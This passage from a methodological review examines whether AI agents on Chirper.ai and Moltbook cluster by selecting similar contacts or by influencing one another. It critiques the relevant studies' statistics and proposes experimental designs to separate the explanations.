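Here Xᵢ(t) is agent i's standardized score in week t, and Fᵢ(t−1) is the previous week's average score for the accounts it follows. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between agents, and τ(t) absorbs anything that affects all agents equally in a given week. The coefficient φ captures an agent's return to its own usual level. A positive γ means agents move towards the accounts they follow. The estimate of γ was close to zero early in the year, clearly positive in weeks 33 to 48, and uncertain after that. The agents therefore seem to have first chosen accounts similar to themselves and later adapted to them.

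The term τ(t) would absorb a change of language model that affected every agent in the same way. But Chirper used a pool of models, and agents that shared one could both follow each other and shift together. It is unclear which models these were, because the paper names Claude 3.7 as the main one, but Anthropic released it in 2025, after the data end. Researchers could apply the same method to weekly scores for honesty or privacy, which would be much closer to a test for value clusters.

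### Political leanings on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy came closest to measuring values by studying ideology. They selected 168,591 posts that contained political terms and had GPT-4o-mini label each one three times, playing a liberal, a conservative and a moderate. They used the majority label, and human annotators settled the remaining cases. This left 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, 1,678 of them liberal and 310 conservative. The table compares the follow links among these agents with earlier figures for people.

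| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Links between the two sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Links within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| One-sidedness of each agent's contacts | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

The first row suggests strong separation and the third suggests very little, but the two results can be reconciled. With 84% of the agents on the liberal side, about 26% of links would cross between the sides by chance, so a ratio of 0.34 means that about 9% did. Assortativity also accounts for how many links each side has. A value of 0.13 would fit if conservative agents, 16% of the sample, had only about 5% of the link ends. In that case, links between the sides were rare mainly because conservative agents had few links of any kind, not because the two sides avoided each other.

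Most of the one-sidedness score of 0.78, which Hashemi and Macy interpret as heightened polarization, reflects the sample's liberal majority. The measure is 0 if an agent's contacts are evenly split and 1 if they are all on one side. An agent whose contacts matched the sample, 84% liberal and 16% conservative, would already score 0.69.

They also scored agents' attitudes to humans from −1 to 1 and found two peaks near the extremes. An agent with only one post on the subject can score only −1, 0 or 1, so agents with few posts could produce much of this pattern. The paper does not report whether the two groups were also separated in the network.

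Information about an agent's neighbours helped to predict its politics. A model given only the agent's description had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 64%, and adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised it to 69%. This improvement would appear whether agents choose like-minded neighbours or adopt their neighbours' views.

### Moltbook's first twelve days

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, and each has a file describing its personality. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

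*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts from the first twelve days and measured how similar each post was to the ten posts most like it from the same day. This similarity rose for about three days and then stayed level. It should have kept rising if agents had been gathering into ever tighter groups. The average content of each day's posts also settled quickly, while individual posts remained very different from one another.

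This is good evidence against clusters that keep tightening, but not against clusters that formed in the first days and then held steady, because an HK population that has split and stopped moving would also produce a flat line.

Li and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each account's posts and found only modest shifts in unrelated directions, with no general movement towards the platform's average. Accounts also did not begin to write more like their own posts that had received the most votes.

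The study's most direct test of influence compared 20 posts that an account wrote before commenting on another account's post with 20 that it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the other account's post than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day.

This test could miss some influence because agents choose which posts to comment on. Suppose an agent usually writes about music, spends a day on privacy, and comments on a privacy post because it fits that day's topic. Without any influence, its next posts would drift back to music and away from the post it commented on. If they instead stay as close to that post as its earlier posts were, the comment may have had an effect that the average does not show. The random posts do not correct for this, because the agent did not choose them. The test also covers only very active accounts,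 with at least 40 posts in twelve days, and it measures what they wrote about rather than what they valued.

Moltbook's named forums share many authors, so they are not separate populations. *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, from March 2026, compared five of them with matching communities on Reddit. The overlap in authors between communities was 33.8% on Moltbook and 0.5% on Reddit. A difference in content between two Moltbook forums may therefore come from the same agents adapting to the topic.

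### Human operators behind the accounts

People steered many of the accounts, though nobody knows exactly how many. The security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and reported that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. If one person registers dozens of agents with the same instructions, those agents form a cluster before any of them has read a post.

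Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human steering from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt one at any moment. For each of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as probably autonomous (26.5%) and those with values above 1 as probably steered by people (36.8%). The remaining 36.7% were unclear.

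The method may miss many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts, at random, half the times it wakes. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, so the method would class it as unclear even though nobody prompted it. The agent would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to fall below 0.5, the cutoff for autonomous agents.

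A 44-hour shutdown after the security breach offered a check on whether irregular timing indicates human steering, because people had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself can make timing irregular. An agent with nine four-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap has a coefficient of variation of 1.5, so it would count as steered by a person unless the calculation leaves out the long gap.

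Other figures in the paper do not depend on this classification. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within seconds of one another. Posts that followed suggestions in the platform's instruction file received 4.2 times as much engagement as others. Ning Li also cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of messages copied popular templates. Bulk posting, common instructions and copied text can all make accounts look alike even if they share no values.

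### Data that would separate the explanations

Better statistics alone cannot solve this problem. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, cites a 2011 paper in which Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argued that homophily and contagion are "generically confounded" in observational network studies. For example, the descriptions of two agents may both mention a love of animals. The agents start following each other because both post about cats. Months later, when farming becomes a popular topic, one argues for a ban on cages and then the other does too. The first seems to have persuaded the second, but both may have been acting on their descriptions.

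An operator could measure each new agent's values by asking it to make a set of choices before it reads anything on the platform, and could repeat the test every week without adding the answers to its memory. The operator would also need to record each agent's description, language and model, including any later change of model. Researchers could then compare agents that started out alike but later had different contacts.

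Researchers would also need a log of every post that each agent saw, including those it ignored, to tell selective exposure from selective influence. Follow links are a poor substitute, because agents also find posts through searches and general feeds. Among the accounts that Ning Li classified as autonomous, 85.9% of first contacts came through new posts.

If logs of Chirper's early feeds exist, researchers could use them to measure influence between agents without running a new experiment. The software drew each feed at random from a larger pool of posts, so some agents saw more opposing posts than others by chance. Researchers could check whether these agents' later posts moved further towards the opposing side.

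The effect of filtering itself requires a change in the ranking rule. Suppose an operator replaces a feed that favours similar posts with a random one. The explanations then lead to different expectations:

| Source of the clusters | Values before contact | After the change to a random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared descriptions or models | Already clustered | Clusters remain |
| Agents choose similar contacts but do not influence each other | Already different | Contacts mix, but values stay the same |
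| The filter limits which agents influence each other | Not clustered | Clusters move together |
| The filter created clusters, and agents now discount distant views | Not clustered | Clusters remain |

The first and last rows differ only in what happened before contact, so changing the ranking without the earlier measurements could mislead. The operator should also change the ranking only for randomly chosen groups of agents, because if everyone switches on the same day, a new model or a popular topic could cause the same shift. Switching individual agents would not work well, because those with the new feed would still write posts that the others read.
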